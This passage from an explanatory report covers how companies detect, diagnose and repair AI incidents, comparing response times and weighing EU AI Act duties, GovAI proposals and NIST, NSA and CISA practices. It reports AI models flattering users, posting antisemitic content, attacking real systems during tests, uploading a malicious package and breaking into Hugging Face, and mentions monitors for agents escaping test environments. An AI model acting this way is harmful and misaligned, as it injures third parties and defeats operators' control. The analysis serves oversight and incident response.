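Hoefer points out that the false tip involved at least three separate response times. A company may be slow to notice a fault, find its cause, or tell the people affected. The last two stages can overlap, because the company can warn people before it knows the cause.

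The table compares the false tip, which came from a test, with faults in public products. Blank cells mark intervals that can't be calculated from the published dates.

| Case | From the start of the fault to noticing | From noticing to finding a cause | From noticing to telling others |
|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip, 2026 | About ten weeks | | One to two weeks |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Three days at most | About five days, for a provisional explanation | Less than a week |
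| Grok's antisemitic posts, 2025 | Less than a day | About three days | About a day, for a partial explanation |
| Claude serving faults, 2025 | 24 days until complaints jumped | 11 days at most, for two of the bugs | 11 days, for a brief notice |
| Claude Code's decline, 2026 | | More than a week, for one of three changes | |
| Codex's slow libraries, 2025–26 | 99 days, by an outside programmer | The programmer's report included the cause | |

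Companies noticed quickly when the fault was obvious to everyone, as with Grok's posts, and more slowly when the damage was scattered or happened where nobody was looking. The January 2026 intrusion described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) went unnoticed even longer, until August. Better attribution methods would not have shortened that delay, because nobody knew there was anything to explain.

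Slow detection does make attribution harder, though, because the company may have deleted the logs by then.

After Anthropic's October report, the White House task force on AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. In Philadelphia, such a rule would have shortened the delay by two weeks at most, because the other ten weeks would have passed before anyone had something to disclose.

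### Repairing a system without destroying the evidence

A repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong. If the supplier of the chatbot that decides on home nursing visits deletes the injured patient's stored notes, the harm may stop, but nobody can then test whether the notes caused it. OpenAI's shutdown of the model behind most of the Hugging Face agents was a sensible precaution, but it had a similar effect.

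Article 20 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, if the provider has reason to consider that the system breaks the act's rules. Under Article 73(6), a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

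The two articles conflict less than they seem to. Article 73(6) restricts investigations, not every repair, and the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't need their permission. The supplier could notify the regulator and, a few minutes later, stop the chatbot from cancelling visits. Some actions are both a repair and an investigation, such as turning memory off to see whether the harm stops, so a careful supplier would notify the regulator before doing either. The regulator then has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures of its own.

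An unsettled cause can also weaken Article 20. A supplier that blames the patient for manipulating the chatbot may decide it has no reason to think its system breaks the rules, and leave the chatbot running unchanged.

The supplier can avoid most of the practical conflict between stopping the harm quickly and finding its cause if it copies the setup before changing anything. It can save the prompt, the stored notes, the tool settings and the exact text the model received, and ask the developer to keep the model version. Engineers can then make several repairs to the live system at once, which stops the harm sooner, and test each repair separately on the copy. Other companies' databases and web pages are harder to preserve because they may already have changed.

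### Acting before the cause is known

When harm is frequent, waiting for a diagnosis can expose many more people to it. Suppose the pharmacy has 1,000 conversations a day, a fifth of them with a harmful reply, and needs three days to find the cause. If it waits, customers will receive about 600 harmful replies. If it turns memory off at once, the rate falls to 3% and they will receive about 90. It can do this without deciding whether the new model or the memory contributed more to the harm, and it can turn memory back on later.

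This harms other customers, however. While memory is off, a note about a person's penicillin allergy no longer protects them. Going back to an earlier model restores its faults and removes its successor's improvements, which is why OpenAI would not go back further than the late-March version of GPT-4o.

Suspending a whole service can do more harm than the fault. If the city switched off its chatbot, patients who needed nursing visits might wait longer for approval. Staff could instead confirm every cancellation, which would deal with the known danger and leave the rest of the service running. Restricting one person's account affects fewer people, but it is a poor precaution when that person may be the victim. Someone in distress who loses access may not come back, even if the company restores the account.

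Companies can weigh these consequences more easily before an incident. Saul (2026), who manages the team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises companies to draw up a decision tree in advance. It should show what they can isolate without breaking the live service and what would happen if they did nothing.

Some safeguards work whatever the cause. By the end of August 2026, before it published its analysis of why its models had attacked real systems, Anthropic had deployed a program that monitors agents for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The program blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, whether the model or a bad setting was responsible. It would probably have missed the false police tip, though, because that test was supposed to use real web pages.

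After a quick repair, it is also tempting to stop looking for the cause. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its cybersecurity incidents in July, it said that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The same partner had built the tests in all four incidents Anthropic eventually found, so the setup might have seemed enough to explain them.

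Disconnecting the tests from the internet would have prevented the harm. SecurityWeek reports that in the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package that 15 outside parties installed. But Anthropic's test with an edited transcript suggests that the model would still have had the same disposition to attack. That fix would not have helped an integrator that had given the same model internet access for other work.

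### Proposals for finding causes sooner

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends changes to reporting laws in US states and the EU. Several of these changes could make diagnosis faster.

Agent attribution usually means tracing an action to the agent that took it and the company behind that agent. More reliable attribution would have helped the Philadelphia police, who could not have known that an AI model had written the tip. Attribution has worked inside one company, where METR could use OpenAI's transcripts to connect almost any message on the agents' message board with its author. It is much harder across companies, as the unresolved dispute over OpenAI's agents and the software registry RubyGems shows. Even perfect tracing would show only whose agent had acted, and the company would still have to find out why.

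GovAI also wants the law to specify which data developers must preserve. Companies already keep some records, but they choose which ones and for how long. Of the proposals, this requirement would probably help diagnosis most, because an investigator can repeat a test or correct an analysis but can't recover a deleted context.

Independent investigation has been tried twice, both times voluntarily, in METR's short visit to OpenAI and its longer engagement with Anthropic. The work at OpenAI improved the public account of why the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it left important questions open. EU law would not have required that work. There is little evidence yet that outside investigators find causes faster than a company's own engineers. They are more useful for checking an explanation that suits the company.

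Candid reports also create legal risks. Hoefer notes that a report showing what failed and what engineers knew would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as well as other developers. GovAI therefore suggests pilot schemes that give companies some legal protection for reporting early. Too much protection would make it harder for injured people to prove their cases, so a pilot would have to show that companies disclose more. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to plan their repairs and checking later that they have made them. This would help when a temporary repair has removed the pressure to look for the cause.

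On 16 October 2026 three US agencies issued voluntary advice for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They are the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses the administration's official term for AI in its title, and says that the practices may also suit companies that deploy such agents. They include:

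- limiting an agent's access to what its task requires;
- building ways to block or stop it quickly;
- rehearsing the response to an incident;
- giving outsiders a channel for reporting harm;
- collecting evidence as well as shutting down the unwanted activity;
- checking and strengthening containment before the agents resume work.

Hoefer adds that the agencies call for tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis. Anthropic's decision to keep internet access off until it has tested its monitoring resembles the advice on resuming work, although Anthropic announced the decision a week earlier. The practices are too new for anyone to know whether they shorten diagnosis.

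NIST, NSA and CISA's central definition also depends on the cause. They define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or controls. They treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor as instructed, so an organisation may not know at first whether it has a control incident. This uncertainty matters less than it does under a reporting law, because the organisation can preserve evidence and stop the agent in either case.

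In its NIST workshop presentation *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, warned against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The EU's rules partly address this concern by allowing an incomplete first report. The Forum also rightly points out that a duty to report doesn't give a company the ability to respond.

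A simpler proposal is to keep a version record for every part of a system and attach the relevant versions to each reply. For the pharmacy, the record of one reply would identify the model version, serving settings, system prompt, scaffolding, retrieved notes and permissions. If only the model and the prompt differed between replies from before and after the trouble began, the pharmacy would have two main explanations to test first. It could not tell from the record which was right, and something outside the record, such as a web page, might also have changed.

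Companies have tried parts of this. Replicate gives each model deployment an identifying code, and xAI publishes Grok's prompts. But Grok's failure in July 2025 showed that an incomplete record can mislead an investigator. Memory is the hardest part to include, because a company needs the old notes to replay a conversation, but a user who deletes a note expects it to be gone. Keeping old notes for a short, stated period would be a reasonable compromise, but it wouldn't help with a harm that takes ten weeks to notice.

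Others besides large developers also need such records. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that open models and the agents built on them urgently need independent incident reporting. By early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, many of them for finance and business. An integrator that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the exact weights, which makes a replay easier. But it also has to make every repair itself, because the developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy.
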